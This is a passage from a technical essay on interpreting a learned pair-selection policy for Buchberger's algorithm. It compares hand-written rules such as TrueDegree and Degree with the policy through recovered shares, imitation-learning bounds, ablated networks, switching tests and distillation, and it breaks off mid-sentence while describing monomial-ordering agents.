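In other reinforcement-learning tasks, a small share of decisions can account for most of a policy's performance. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) measured this by replacing some of a policy's actions with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. They ran the policy many times. Whenever a run reached a new state, they chose at random whether to use the default in that state for the rest of the run. They marked each run as a pass or a fail, for example according to whether the reward exceeded a threshold. For each state, they counted the passing and failing runs with the policy's own action and with the default. To rank the states by importance, they put these four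 counts into formulas that programmers use to locate faulty lines of code.

To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies that keep the original action only in the top-ranked states and use a default action elsewhere. On grid worlds, Atari games and a pole-balancing task, these policies performed as well as the originals or slightly worse, often while using the default in 90% of states. Ranking states by how often the program visited them did not produce good pruned policies. In the balancing task, for instance, the pole is near the centre most of the time, but the important decisions come when it is about to fall.

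Common states dominate an agreement rate, as they do a ranking by visits. A rule could match a policy at 90% of steps and miss most of the gain, or match at only 10% and capture most of it. The proportions may differ in Buchberger's algorithm, where the natural default action would be Degree's choice. Replacing the policy's choices with Degree's in some states and counting the extra additions would show where the 50 additions per ideal come from.

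Running time varies widely across whole runs of Buchberger's algorithm. Shafiq and colleagues timed Degree, Normal, Sugar and their entropy rule on 1,000 random systems similar to the policy's training inputs. Each system had ten polynomials of degree up to 20 in three variables, most of them binomials. Degree was the fastest of the four on 172 systems and Sugar on only 72, but Sugar took less time in total, 13.2 minutes compared with 18.6 for Degree. Degree's mean time was 1.12 seconds and its median 0.012 seconds, so a small number of slow runs made up most of its total.

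### States that only the rule reaches

All three agreement rates come from states the policy reached by its own choices. A rule that runs alone soon reaches different states. The first time it disagrees with the policy, it may add a different polynomial to the list, which creates different pairs and makes different reductions possible. The agreement rates don't measure how the rule behaves along this new path or how much computation the path takes.

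Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, has the same problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound, so that the possible extra cost grows with the square of the run's length. In the present case, the policy is the expert and the hand-written rule is the imitator. Let T be the number of steps in a run, let ε be the average probability per step that the imitator differs from the expert on the expert's states, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Then

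cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + T²ε.

The probability that the imitator makes at least one mistake during the run is at most Tε. After its first mistake, it may be in unfamiliar states, where every remaining step could have the maximum cost of 1. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a sequence-prediction problem in which a program trained with the correct previous output must use its own previous output when it runs alone. For an error rate ε, they give the expected number of mistakes in a sequence of length T as

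T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With ε = 1% and T = 100, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if errors didn't affect later steps.

The bound must be adjusted for Buchberger's algorithm, because a step can use many additions and the number of steps varies. One can divide each step's additions by the largest number possible in a step and take T as the length of the longest run. The bound is then useful only if ε is below 1/T, since T²ε is otherwise at least T, the largest possible total for a run. For runs of 50 steps, the agreement rate would have to be above 98%. Degree's rate of 43.5% implies an ε of at least 56.5%, and TrueDegree's 48.3% implies at least 51.7%, so the bound places no useful limit on the extra additions for either rule. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict that the rules will do badly, and a rule that departs from the policy may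 even find a path with fewer additions.

Later work gave better guarantees for imitation, but under conditions that a hand-written rule doesn't meet. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner copying a deterministic expert can keep its shortfall from growing quadratically with the length of the run if it minimises logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's actions. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, and the set of policies it can choose from must include the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run. A fixed rule such as TrueDegree has no parameters to fit, so it meets the second condition only if it already reproduces the policy. Foster and colleagues also confirm that the bound converting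 error rate into shortfall is still tight in general, even for problems with only three states.

Their analysis looks at whole runs instead of single steps, which suggests that, for deterministic choices, it is more informative to count the runs in which a rule would have made every choice the policy made. The rule and the policy perform identically on those inputs, so only runs with at least one mismatch can differ in performance. High agreement per step can still leave few fully matching runs. At 95% agreement, with independent steps, only 13% of 40-step runs would match throughout.

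### Asking the policy about the rule's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to address the shift in states. It trains the imitator on states that the imitator itself reaches.

1. Record the expert's runs and train an imitator to copy its choices.
2. Run the imitator and collect the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
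4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the imitator, and repeat from step 2.

The final policy is the version that does best on validation data. The guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right after it. With ε now measured on the imitator's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows linearly with the run length T if u stays small. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is about as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

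In Buchberger's algorithm, recovery is sometimes easy. In the one-variable example, a poor start adds only four pairs. No general limit on u is known for the random binomial systems, where an unhelpful polynomial may create many new pairs before a better one makes it redundant.

Steps 2 and 3 also work for a hand-written rule. One runs the rule, applies the policy's network to every state the rule reaches, and computes a second agreement rate. This is easier than in robotics, where the expert is often a person, because the network can score any queue. If the second rate is much lower than the first, the rule has reached states where the policy would act differently. The policy may also choose poorly in states unlike those in its training, so a mismatch there isn't necessarily the rule's error. Step 4 applies only if the rule can be refit, as a decision tree can, whereas a person would have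 to rewrite TrueDegree.

The second rate still treats all mismatches alike. AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger that *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) introduces, instead trains the imitator to minimise the expert's cost-to-go, meaning the cost still to come if the expert finishes the run. For a state s and a pair p, let Q(s, p) be the number of additions needed to process p and then let the policy finish. The proof by Ross and colleagues of their linear bound contains an identity that weights each mismatch by its effect:

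cost of rule − cost of policy = the sum, over the steps of the rule's run, of Q(s, rule's pair) − Q(s, policy's pair).

A harmless mismatch contributes zero to this sum, one that causes extra additions contributes that number, and one that improves on the policy contributes a negative number. The calculation resembles the one used in training, except that the policy, rather than Degree, finishes each run. It would show which of the rule's choices lose the policy's savings, but it would require many extra runs. Computing the total on the left takes only two runs per input, one with the rule and one with the policy.

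## Running the rule in the policy's place

*Learning selection strategies in Buchberger's algorithm* reports how many polynomial additions each hand-written rule needs when it runs without the network. On 10,000 ideals from the distribution 3-20-10 weighted, TrueDegree averaged 120.3 additions and the monomial-first rule averaged 134.2, compared with about 136 for Degree and 85.6 for the trained policy. TrueDegree therefore needed 41% more additions than the policy, and the monomial-first rule needed almost as many as Degree.

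The recovered share expresses these costs as parts of the learned gain:

recovered share = (baseline's cost − rule's cost) / (baseline's cost − policy's cost).

The recovered share is 0% for a rule that needs as many additions as the baseline and 100% for a rule that needs as many as the policy. It is negative if the rule needs more than the baseline. With Degree as the baseline, the learned gain is 136 − 85.6 = 50.4 additions. TrueDegree saves 15.7 of them, a recovered share of 31%, and the monomial-first rule saves 1.8, or 3.6%. Degree's average is rounded and could be anywhere from 135.5 to 136.5, so the monomial-first rule's share could be between 2.6% and 4.5%. The rounding changes TrueDegree's share by less than one percentage point.

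This result would have been hard to predict from the agreement rates. TrueDegree's rate is less than five points above Degree's, yet TrueDegree recovers almost a third of the gain, while Degree by definition recovers none.

One has to average the addition counts over the ideals before dividing, because the ratio for a single ideal can be meaningless. Suppose Degree needs 200 additions on one ideal, the rule 150 and the policy 100, and on another they need 50, 46 and 49. The ratios are 50% and 400%, which average to 225%. The totals give (250 − 196) / (250 − 149), or 53%, which is a sensible summary.

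Even a correctly computed share measures only how much the rule saves relative to the policy, and the two may make their savings on different inputs. If the policy saves 100 additions on one ideal and none on a second, while a rule saves none on the first and 30 on the second, the rule's recovered share is 30% although it reproduces none of the policy's savings. TrueDegree may therefore reproduce less than 31% of the policy's savings when the two are compared ideal by ideal. It could also reproduce more if it does worse than Degree on some ideals, because those losses lower its average saving. Measuring the overlap would require the savings on each ideal, but the paper gives only averages for the hand-written rules.

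### The choice of baseline

The recovered share depends strongly on the baseline. Random picking needs about 178 additions on this distribution, so the policy saves 92.4 additions relative to it.

| Strategy | Average additions | Recovered share, counted from Degree | Recovered share, counted from Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 178 | −83% | 0% |
| Degree | 136 | 0% | 45% |
| Monomial-first | 134.2 | 4% | 47% |
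| TrueDegree | 120.3 | 31% | 62% |
| Policy | 85.6 | 100% | 100% |

Counted from Random, TrueDegree seems to explain most of what the policy does. But Degree, a rule that programmers had long before anyone trained a network, already scores 45% on that scale. Let h be Degree's share counted from Random. For any rule,

share from Random = h + (1 − h) × share from Degree.

For TrueDegree this is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.31, or 62%. The equation has the same form as the correction for chance agreement, with Degree replacing random picking. The share counted from Degree excludes the part of the saving that needed no new idea.

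Both figures are useful. The share from Random measures how well a rule orders pairs relative to the best strategy in the comparison. The share from Degree measures how much of the policy's advantage over existing practice the rule accounts for, and that advantage is what needs explaining.

When there is more than one existing rule, the share of the gain that a candidate rule recovers depends on which one is the baseline. On Shafiq and colleagues' general polynomials, with ten generators of degree up to 10 in three variables, the retrained policy's gain is 140 over Degree and 106 over Normal. A rule scoring 242 on the same measure would recover 50% of the first gain and 34% of the second. The strongest existing rule is the fairest baseline, because a weaker one gives the candidate credit for savings that were already available.

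### Sampling error

Each average is taken over 10,000 random ideals, and another 10,000 would give a slightly different average. If the number of additions a strategy uses has standard deviation σ across ideals, its average over n ideals has a standard error of σ/√n. For Degree, σ is about 50 additions, so the standard error is about 50/√10,000 = 0.5 additions.

Peifer and colleagues gave no standard deviations for the two hand-written rules. If theirs resemble Degree's, and if each strategy ran on its own independent sample, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

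√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7.

TrueDegree's advantage of 15.7 additions is about 22 standard errors, far too large to be explained by sampling error. The monomial-first rule's advantage of 1.8 additions is only about 2.5 standard errors, a gap that would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the two rules were equally good. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the unrounded gap could be as small as 1.3 additions.

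Under the same assumptions, the rough 95% ranges for the recovered shares are 29% to 34% for TrueDegree and 1% to 6% for the monomial-first rule. The monomial-first rule probably helps a little, but its contribution alone is small even at the top of its range.

Differences in tie-breaking may affect the monomial-first rule's result more than sampling error does. Shafiq and colleagues describe Degree as breaking ties by taking the oldest pair. If one program runs Degree with that tie-break and another runs the monomial-first rule with a different one, the tie-break alone could produce a gap of 1.8 additions. In the tests on general polynomials, replacing Degree with Normal, which mainly changes how ties are broken, cut the average number of additions by less than 1% to 14%, depending on the distribution. By comparison, the monomial-first rule improves on Degree by 1.3%.

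The policy's figure comes from the best of three models that Peifer and colleagues trained. Keeping the best is reasonable if the aim is a good policy, but a policy from a typical training run would probably need somewhat more additions, which would leave a smaller gain to explain. If a typical policy needed 90 additions, TrueDegree's reduction of 15.7 would be 34% of the gain.

### Running every strategy on the same ideals

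Running all the strategies on the same ideals removes much of the sampling error in comparing them. A hard ideal tends to be hard for every strategy, so if two strategies run on different samples, part of the difference between their averages reflects which sample had more hard ideals.

Let ρ be the correlation between two rules' costs across ideals. If both costs have standard deviation σ, the average difference on n shared ideals has a standard error of

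σ · √(2(1 − ρ) / n).

With ρ = 0, the standard error is 0.7, as before. With ρ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.22, so a gap of 1.8 additions is 8 standard errors. Independent samples would need ten times as many ideals to reach the same precision.

Degree and the monomial-first rule should be highly correlated. On an ideal where no monomial S-polynomial is ever waiting, the exception never applies, so with the same tie-break the two rules make identical choices and the difference between them is exactly zero. All the evidence about the exception comes from the remaining ideals. A paired test would also show how many of these there are and how often the exception makes things worse.

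Peifer and colleagues compared the classical rules with one another on the same ideals. Shafiq and colleagues did this as standard, running every strategy on the same 2,000 test ideals per distribution. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two strategies by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favor the same strategy.

The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so its result can disagree with a comparison of averages. A few very hard ideals can change an average a lot without affecting the ranks much. Shafiq and colleagues trained a new policy on 17 statistics of each S-polynomial, such as its highest degree and its number of terms. On the distribution with ten generators of degree up to 10, it averaged 148 additions, compared with 172 for the retrained 2020 policy, but the test found no significant difference (p = 0.115). With degree up to 15,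 the new policy beat a third policy, trained on the same statistics of the two polynomials in each pair, by only 3% on average, yet the difference was highly significant (p about 10⁻⁷).

Policies can rank differently by median than by average. With only three generators, the policy given S-polynomial statistics averaged 220 additions and the policy given pair statistics averaged 309, but their medians were 59 and 56. In such cases, a recovered share computed from averages mostly describes the hard ideals, while one computed from medians describes the ordinary ones.

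For binomials of the 2020 type, Degree's standard deviation is a little over a third of its average. For general polynomials of degree up to 10, the standard deviation is 824 and the average is 312, so measuring the average with the same relative precision would take about fifty times as many ideals. This makes the paired design nearly indispensable outside binomials.

### What the count of additions leaves out

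Polynomial additions are a convenient unit because they don't depend on the computer or the programming language. In 2020, the benchmark rules ran in Macaulay2, an established computer algebra system, so comparing running times across programs would have measured the programs as much as the rules. Peifer and colleagues left tests of real running time to later work.

The count includes the subtraction that forms an S-polynomial only when the algorithm processes the pair. A rule that inspects S-polynomials before choosing may form many that it never selects, and the count omits these. If a program stores every S-polynomial it forms, the uncounted work is one addition for each pair that enters the queue and is later eliminated. TrueDegree's advantage over Degree is 15.7 additions, so it would vanish if elimination removed about 16 waiting pairs per ideal. A program that stored nothing would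 do far more uncounted work, since it would form each waiting pair's S-polynomial again at every step.

For binomials, a program can use the degree formula instead of forming the S-polynomial, so the 15.7 additions are a fair measure of what TrueDegree could save on these inputs. For longer polynomials, the program generally has to form the S-polynomial to find its degree.

Whether that extra work saves time depends on how hard the problem is. Shafiq and colleagues included the time spent forming S-polynomials in the running times for their entropy rule, which stores them for later use. On 1,000 random systems close to the 2020 training distribution, the rule took 1.5 minutes in total and Degree took 18.6 minutes. But on 25 easy benchmark systems from applications, the rule averaged 39 milliseconds and Degree averaged 25. Shafiq and colleagues attributed the slower result to the overhead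 of computing every S-polynomial.

Counting additions can also rank two policies in the opposite order from timing them. In the November tests with degree up to 10, the policy that received statistics of the S-polynomial used 14% fewer additions than the retrained 2020 policy but took 22% longer (10.05 seconds for 2,000 ideals, compared with 8.27). With degree up to 15, it used 19% fewer additions and was slightly faster.

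The recovered share is meaningful for running time only if the policy saves time. In the same tests, Normal can be the rule and Degree the baseline. With ten generators of degree up to 10, Normal recovers 24% of the retrained policy's gain in additions and 29% of its gain in time. With degree up to 5, it recovers about half of the small gain in additions, but the policy is slower than Degree, so the formula gives −7% for time even though there is no gain to recover. In that case, the rule is the better choice for a programmer who wants a faster algorithm. For someone who wants to know what the network learned, the count of additions is the better measure, because training rewarded the network only for reducing additions.

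### How much the two rules explain

Peifer and colleagues present the two rules as understandable strategies, derived from watching the policy, that beat the benchmark rules but perform worse than the policy. England shares this favourable view in the 2022 survey and stresses that nobody had studied preferences for S-polynomials that are monomials or have low degree, perhaps because programs rarely examine an S-polynomial before reducing it. Each preference used alone outperformed the established rules.

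The claim holds for TrueDegree, which can be stated in one sentence and uses 11.5% fewer additions than Degree on a problem where the main rules dated from 1979 and 1991. Someone could have thought of it without ever training a network, but apparently no one had. The claim is much weaker for the monomial-first rule, whose 1.3% saving is small enough to depend on the tie-break.

However, TrueDegree leaves most of the policy's gain unexplained. The policy saves 34.7 more additions per ideal than TrueDegree does, a difference that is 69% of the learned gain and more than twice what TrueDegree itself saves. A rule found by watching a policy can be useful without explaining why the policy is good. The remaining savings could come from a better combination of the same preferences or from patterns in the exponents that nobody has described, and running two rules separately cannot distinguish these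 possibilities.

### Rules that the paper does not run

The paper reports no run that combines the two preferences, and their shares cannot be added without one. The most direct test would be a rule that first takes any pair whose S-polynomial is a monomial and otherwise follows TrueDegree. If the two reductions were independent, this rule would use 136 − 15.7 − 1.8 = 118.5 additions on average. It could need more, because monomial S-polynomials often have low degree and TrueDegree may already take many of them at the right time. It could also need fewer if monomials become more useful once the list contains polynomials of low degree. Of the four averages needed to separate these cases, only the combined rule's is unknown.

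A weighted score would include the published rules as special cases. The degree of a binomial's S-polynomial equals ℓ, the degree of L, minus the smaller of the two drops from lead to tail. One can therefore give each pair the value

ℓ − λ · (smaller drop) − b · m,

where m is 1 if the S-polynomial is a monomial and 0 otherwise, and pick the pair with the lowest value. Setting λ = 0 and b = 0 gives Degree, λ = 1 and b = 0 gives TrueDegree, and λ = 0 with a very large b gives the monomial-first rule. In the earlier queue, (g₁, g₂) has ℓ = 6 and a smaller drop of 3, while (g₁, g₃) has ℓ = 5 and a smaller drop of 0. The values are 6 − 3λ and 5, so the choice changes at λ = 1/3. Nothing in the published results suggests that the best λ is exactly 0 or 1. It could even be greater than 1, which would favour large drops more strongly than the degree of the S-polynomial does.

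A moderate fixed bonus b would soften the monomial-first rule into the milder preference that the agreement rates suggest. Taking a monomial at random 31.7% of the time would reproduce only how often the policy takes one. The policy may be choosing among monomials by their exponents, and a fixed bonus at least lets the degree influence which ones the rule takes.

Shafiq and colleagues suggest combining their entropy rule with Sugar in a similar way, either as a weighted sum or as a two-stage selector. A two-stage version of TrueDegree could break ties by the degree of L or by the full monomial ordering, which would also show how much of the 15.7 additions depends on the tie-break.

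Trying five values of λ and five of b would take 25 runs, each without a network. The values would have to be chosen on one set of ideals and tested on another, since the best of 25 averages on a single set will look better than it is. If the best pair brought the average close to 85.6, a one-line rule would explain the policy's advantage. If the average stayed near 118, the rest of the advantage would have to come from something other than the degree of L, the smaller drop and whether the S-polynomial is a monomial, or from combining these three in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.

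## Limiting what the policy can see or compute

Running a hand-written rule tests one guess about what the policy does. Researchers can also test the policy without such a guess by removing part of the network's input or making the network smaller, retraining it from scratch, and measuring how much of the learned gain remains. If the restricted policy gains almost as much as the original, most of the gain doesn't require the removed input or capacity.

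Peifer and colleagues trained several variants of the policy on the distribution where the original averages 85.6 additions and Degree averages 136. In the table, "share kept" means the recovered share, measured with Degree as the baseline.

| Variant | What changed | Average additions | Share of the learned gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Nothing | 85.6 | 100% |
| Leads only | Input | 90.0 | 91% |
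| Four hidden units | Network size | about 100 | about 71% |
| Pairs-left value function | Training | 95.2 | 81% |
| No value function | Training | 103.2 | 65% |

### A policy that sees only the leads

The lead-only policy receives six exponents per pair instead of twelve, those of the two leading monomials. It needs 4.4 more additions per ideal than the original, an increase of 5.1%. (The paper's table prints 5.4%, which doesn't match its own averages.)

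Without the tails, no network can compute the degree of an S-polynomial or determine whether it is a monomial. In two earlier examples, the pair x³y + z and xy³ + y has the same leads, x³y and xy³, as the pair x³y + x² and xy³ + 2y², so the lead-only network gives both pairs the same score. However, the first pair's S-polynomial has two terms and degree 3, while the second pair's is a monomial of degree 4.

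The lead-only policy therefore cannot directly prefer S-polynomials that are monomials or have low degree, as the monomial-first rule and TrueDegree do. It still keeps 91% of the gain, whereas TrueDegree, which uses the tails, recovers 31%. This suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on either preference.

The lead-only policy has the same information as Degree and Normal, but it uses 34% fewer additions than Degree. What needs explaining is therefore how, on these ideals, it makes much better use of the same lead monomials than the experts' rules do. A rule based on leads would also still take little computation for longer polynomials, because it never needs the S-polynomial.

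### How far the inference holds

The lead-only result shows what a network can do without the tails, but the original network might still use them. If the leads and the tails each contain enough information for most of the savings, a network retrained without one of them could perform almost as well, even if the original policy uses both. The retrained network may have found a different strategy.

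Agreement rates could help settle this. The original policy picks a pair whose S-polynomial has the lowest degree at 48.3% of steps. If the lead-only policy picked such a pair about as often on the same states, the original's apparent preference could be a by-product of a strategy based on leads. If its rate were much lower, the two policies would probably be choosing differently. A more direct check would keep the original weights but replace the tails in the network's input with tails from other binomials whose leads have the same degree. A large rise in additions would show that the original policy relies on the tails.

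Another complication is that leads partly predict tails. For each term of a starting binomial, the generator draws a degree uniformly at random, up to 20, and then draws a monomial of that degree. The term with the higher degree becomes the lead. If the lead has degree D, the tail's degree is spread almost evenly from 1 to D, so the drop in degree from lead to tail averages about D/2.

A network can use this to estimate the degree of an S-polynomial, which is ℓ, the degree of L, minus the smaller of the two drops. For two leads of degrees D₁ ≤ D₂, treating the drops as independent and evenly spread gives

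average smaller drop ≈ D₁/2 − D₁²/(6D₂).

Suppose one waiting pair has leads of degree 18 and 18 with ℓ = 20, and another has leads of degree 3 and 17 with ℓ = 19. Degree picks the second pair. The estimated degrees of the S-polynomials are about 20 − 6 = 14 and 19 − 1 = 18, so a policy that used the estimate to favor low-degree S-polynomials, as TrueDegree does, would pick the first pair without access to any tails.

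This weakens the inference but doesn't overturn it. TrueDegree uses the exact degree and recovers less than a third of the gain, so a rough estimate of the same number is unlikely to recover 91% on its own. The formula also describes only the starting binomials, because reduction produces polynomials with a different mix of leads and tails. It is harder to predict from the leads whether an S-polynomial is a monomial, since for two binomials this requires exponents to match exactly. One could remove the clue by training the lead-only policy on binomials whose drops don't depend on the lead's degree.

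In the November experiments on general polynomials, however, Shafiq and colleagues trained two policies on polynomial statistics, and the one given the S-polynomial's 17 numbers needed fewer additions than the one given the pair's 34. The reduction ranged from 3.2% to 28.9% across the five distributions and was statistically significant on every one.

However, the network in the 34-number version cannot work out ℓ, which even Degree uses, because its statistics include the degree of each lead but not the separate exponents. For example, x³y, xy³ and x³z all have degree 4, but L has degree 6 for x³y and xy³ and degree 5 for x³y and x³z. Part of the advantage of the S-polynomial statistics may come from the missing ℓ.

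The retrained 2020 policy is a better comparison because it does receive separate exponents. The policy with S-polynomial statistics needed 6% to 20% fewer additions than it on average, and the difference was significant on four of the five distributions. Information about the S-polynomial therefore seems to help more for general polynomials than the tails do for binomials, where the gain is 5%. Shafiq and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would decide for each pair whether to use quick-to-compute features of the leading monomials or compute the S-polynomial.

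### A network with four hidden units

While choosing a network design, Peifer and colleagues also tried one and two hidden layers of 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 256 units, training each network once. Networks with at least 32 units did clearly better than smaller ones, and a second layer made no major difference. But the smallest network, with four hidden units and all twelve exponents as input, still averaged around 100 additions during training.

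That network has 12 × 4 = 48 input weights, 4 biases in the hidden layer, 4 output weights and 1 output bias, or 57 adjustable numbers. The full network has 1,793. The 57 can be cut further without changing any choice. The output bias adds the same amount to every pair's score, so it has no effect on the ranking. The size of each output weight can be moved into the hidden unit, since multiplying (u)₊ by a positive number is the same as multiplying u by it. If x stands for the twelve exponents, the score becomes

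± (w₁·x + c₁)₊ ± (w₂·x + c₂)₊ ± (w₃·x + c₃)₊ ± (w₄·x + c₄)₊.

Each w contains twelve weights and each c is one number, which makes 52 numbers and four signs. A programmer could write this as one line of code with a short table of constants.

The exact formula for Degree also takes four units, and the formula given earlier for TrueDegree takes five. The four-unit network saves about 36 additions relative to Degree, more than twice TrueDegree's 15.7. So a function no larger than Degree, built from the same kind of terms, achieves roughly 71% of the learned gain. This suggests that there is a compact rule that nobody has named. The rule may still be hard to put into words, because the network's 52 fitted numbers may not correspond to any concept as simple as "lowest degree".

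The 71% figure is rough because it comes from a single training run. If the four-unit network's true average were 95 additions, the share would be 81%, and if it were 105, the share would be 62%. The network's score was also measured during training, whereas the original's 85.6 was measured on 10,000 new ideals. In the first stage of this search, Peifer and colleagues used the faster pairs-left value function, with which a full-size network averages 95.2. If they also used it for the small networks, the four-unit network should be compared with a gain of 136 − 95.2 = 40.8 additions, and it achieves about 88% of that.

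A next step would be to combine the two restrictions. A network with four hidden units that sees only the leads has 33 adjustable numbers. The same simplification reduces these to 28 numbers and four signs. If this network also averaged around 100, the search for a readable rule could focus on six exponents.

### Changes that affect only the training

The networks in the last two rows of the table have the same input and 128 hidden units as the original, and differ only in the value function used in training. The pairs-left version estimates the remaining work from the number of waiting pairs instead of from a Degree run. With no value function, training scores a choice by the work that follows it, without accounting for how hard the ideal was to begin with, so good choices score badly when the ideal happens to be hard.

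Every variant could represent the original policy exactly, so these results show how well each training method finds good weights. They don't show which strategy the good weights compute. The 19% of the gain lost with the pairs-left version therefore doesn't measure the contribution of any part of the strategy.

Removing the tails increases the number of additions by 4.4, compared with 9.6 or 17.6 for changing the training method. Sampling error is small, with a standard error of about 0.4 on the 4.4. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because Peifer and colleagues selected each policy from several runs and save points. A lucky or unlucky run could account for part of the 4.4, so the tails may be more or less useful than they appear.

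In one experiment, Peifer and colleagues also changed the reward to −1 for each pair processed, regardless of how many additions it took. The resulting policy processed 37.9 pairs per ideal on average, compared with 52.9 for Sugar, the best classical rule by this measure. Because this policy was trained on a different reward, its strategy may differ from that of the policy that needs explaining.

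### Switching between the policy and a rule

The restricted networks show how little information is enough, but not where in a run the savings arise. A switching test examines this by replacing the policy with the rule only at chosen steps.

1. Choose a condition on the state, for example that a monomial S-polynomial is available.
2. Run the algorithm with the rule choosing wherever the condition holds and the policy choosing elsewhere.
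3. Run it again with the roles reversed.
4. Compare both averages with those of the policy and the rule running alone.

If replacing the policy with the rule under the condition does not increase the number of additions, the rule is good enough there, even if it chooses differently from the policy. If the reversed run recovers most of the gain, the policy's choices under the condition are enough to produce most of the gain.

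The original training method already computes something close to a switching test, because its value function lets Degree finish the run from every state. Let C(t) be the total number of additions when the policy makes the first t choices and Degree makes the rest. Then

C(t) = additions used in the first t steps − V(s),

where s is the state after t steps and V is the value function. C(0) is Degree's total, and at the end of the run C equals the policy's total. Averaged over ideals, the curve falls from 136 to 85.6, and a plot of it would show whether the savings come early or late. The published averages give only the two end points. The curve would still need care in reading, because a choice that pays off only when the policy follows it up would show its benefit later than the step where the policy made it.

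Nobody appears to have published a switching test for Buchberger's algorithm. The closest examples come from games, control tasks and language models.

In language models, the test compares a base model with the same model after further training by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 competition mathematics problems on which this training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but inserted the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%. By the formula for the recovered share, this is 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% range of 77% to 109%.

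The experiment also compared the trained model's choices with simpler substitutes. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. Zhang and colleagues warn against adding such percentages together, because the effects can overlap.

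*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports that inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text gradually restored the gain, and that inserting a similarly small fraction of the base model's tokens into the trained model's text erased it. The second result shows that the trained model cannot easily recover from a few poor tokens.

Buchberger's algorithm may not have such a small set of decisive steps. At 56.5% of steps, the policy makes a choice that Degree would never make, compared with 4% of positions in the language-model experiment. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't narrow down the important steps much, and a switching test would need another way to find them.

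One option is the ranking method of Pouget and colleagues, which could use Degree as the default because its default action can be a complete policy. Their results also show that a few important states can make up most of a run. In the pole-balancing task, keeping 90% of the original performance required the trained policy in 31% of states and at 22% of steps. In the Atari game DemonAttack, it required the policy in only 20% of states, but those states made up 98% of the steps. In several other games, the pruned policies never reached 90%.

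In the same study's pole-balancing task, a good policy and a poor one agreed on 80% of actions in the most important tenth of states and disagreed mostly in lower-ranked states. Degree is already a competent rule, so the trained policy's advantage over it may likewise come from many choices of lesser importance.

Another way to select steps is to look for critical states. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines a state as critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions, meaning that its action probabilities have low entropy. This definition would need a correction for pair selection, because when only one pair is waiting, the entropy is zero and the state counts as critical even though there is no choice to make.

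*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) instead measures how much the expected result varies between actions. At the second step of the worked example with f₁ and f₂, both pairs lead to the same total, so the variance is zero and the method correctly treats the choice as unimportant.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures a state's importance by its criticality, the average reward lost when random actions replace the policy's for n steps. To measure the learned gain, the test should use Degree's actions for those n steps instead of random ones. Random actions would mostly identify states where any sensible rule is needed, including many where Degree chooses just as well as the policy.

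## Letting a program search for the rule

The policy with four hidden units suggests that a compact rule can achieve most of the learned gain, but a person writing rules by hand can try only a few of the possible rules. In distillation, a program does the search by fitting a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a formula, to a trained policy's choices. Researchers can then test the simpler model as they would a hand-written rule.

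### Trees and formulas

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether an exponent is above 5, and ends at a leaf that holds a choice. To fit one, a program records the policy's choices in many states, finds the test that best separates those choices, and repeats the search on each side of the split. A soft decision tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs at each split and turns it into a probability of going left or right. Its output is an average of the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Gradient descent can train a soft tree, as it does a neural network, but the weighted sums make the tree harder to read.

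Symbolic regression searches for a formula by building expressions from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication, then repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones. It keeps the expression with the lowest error at each length, and the user decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

An influential method for trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, describes it as a DAgger-style procedure, so the tree also learns from states that it reaches itself. VIPER gives each state s the weight

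V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V is the policy's value function and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if action a comes first. The weight is the loss that the worst action would cause, so the fit concentrates on states where a mistake matters. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, point out that VIPER works only for policies with Q-values and that its trees become large because each split tests a single input.

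The choice of inputs largely determines whether a short rule exists. Degree depends on a sum of three maxima, which a tree that tests one exponent at a time can only approximate in small steps. Garrido-Merchán proved that if single-input tests divide each of d inputs into B intervals, a slanted boundary crosses on the order of B^(d−1) cells. For the six exponents of two leads, with ten intervals each, this is on the order of 100,000 cells. If the program instead receives the degree of L and the smaller drop as inputs, Degree is the first input and TrueDegree is the first minus the second.

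### Agents that choose monomial orderings

Bunch and colleagues tried distillation on the other free choice in Buchberger's algorithm, the monomial ordering. Their agents describe an ordering by a weight vector w, which gives each variable a positive weight. The weighted degree of a monomial with exponents α₁, …, αₙ is

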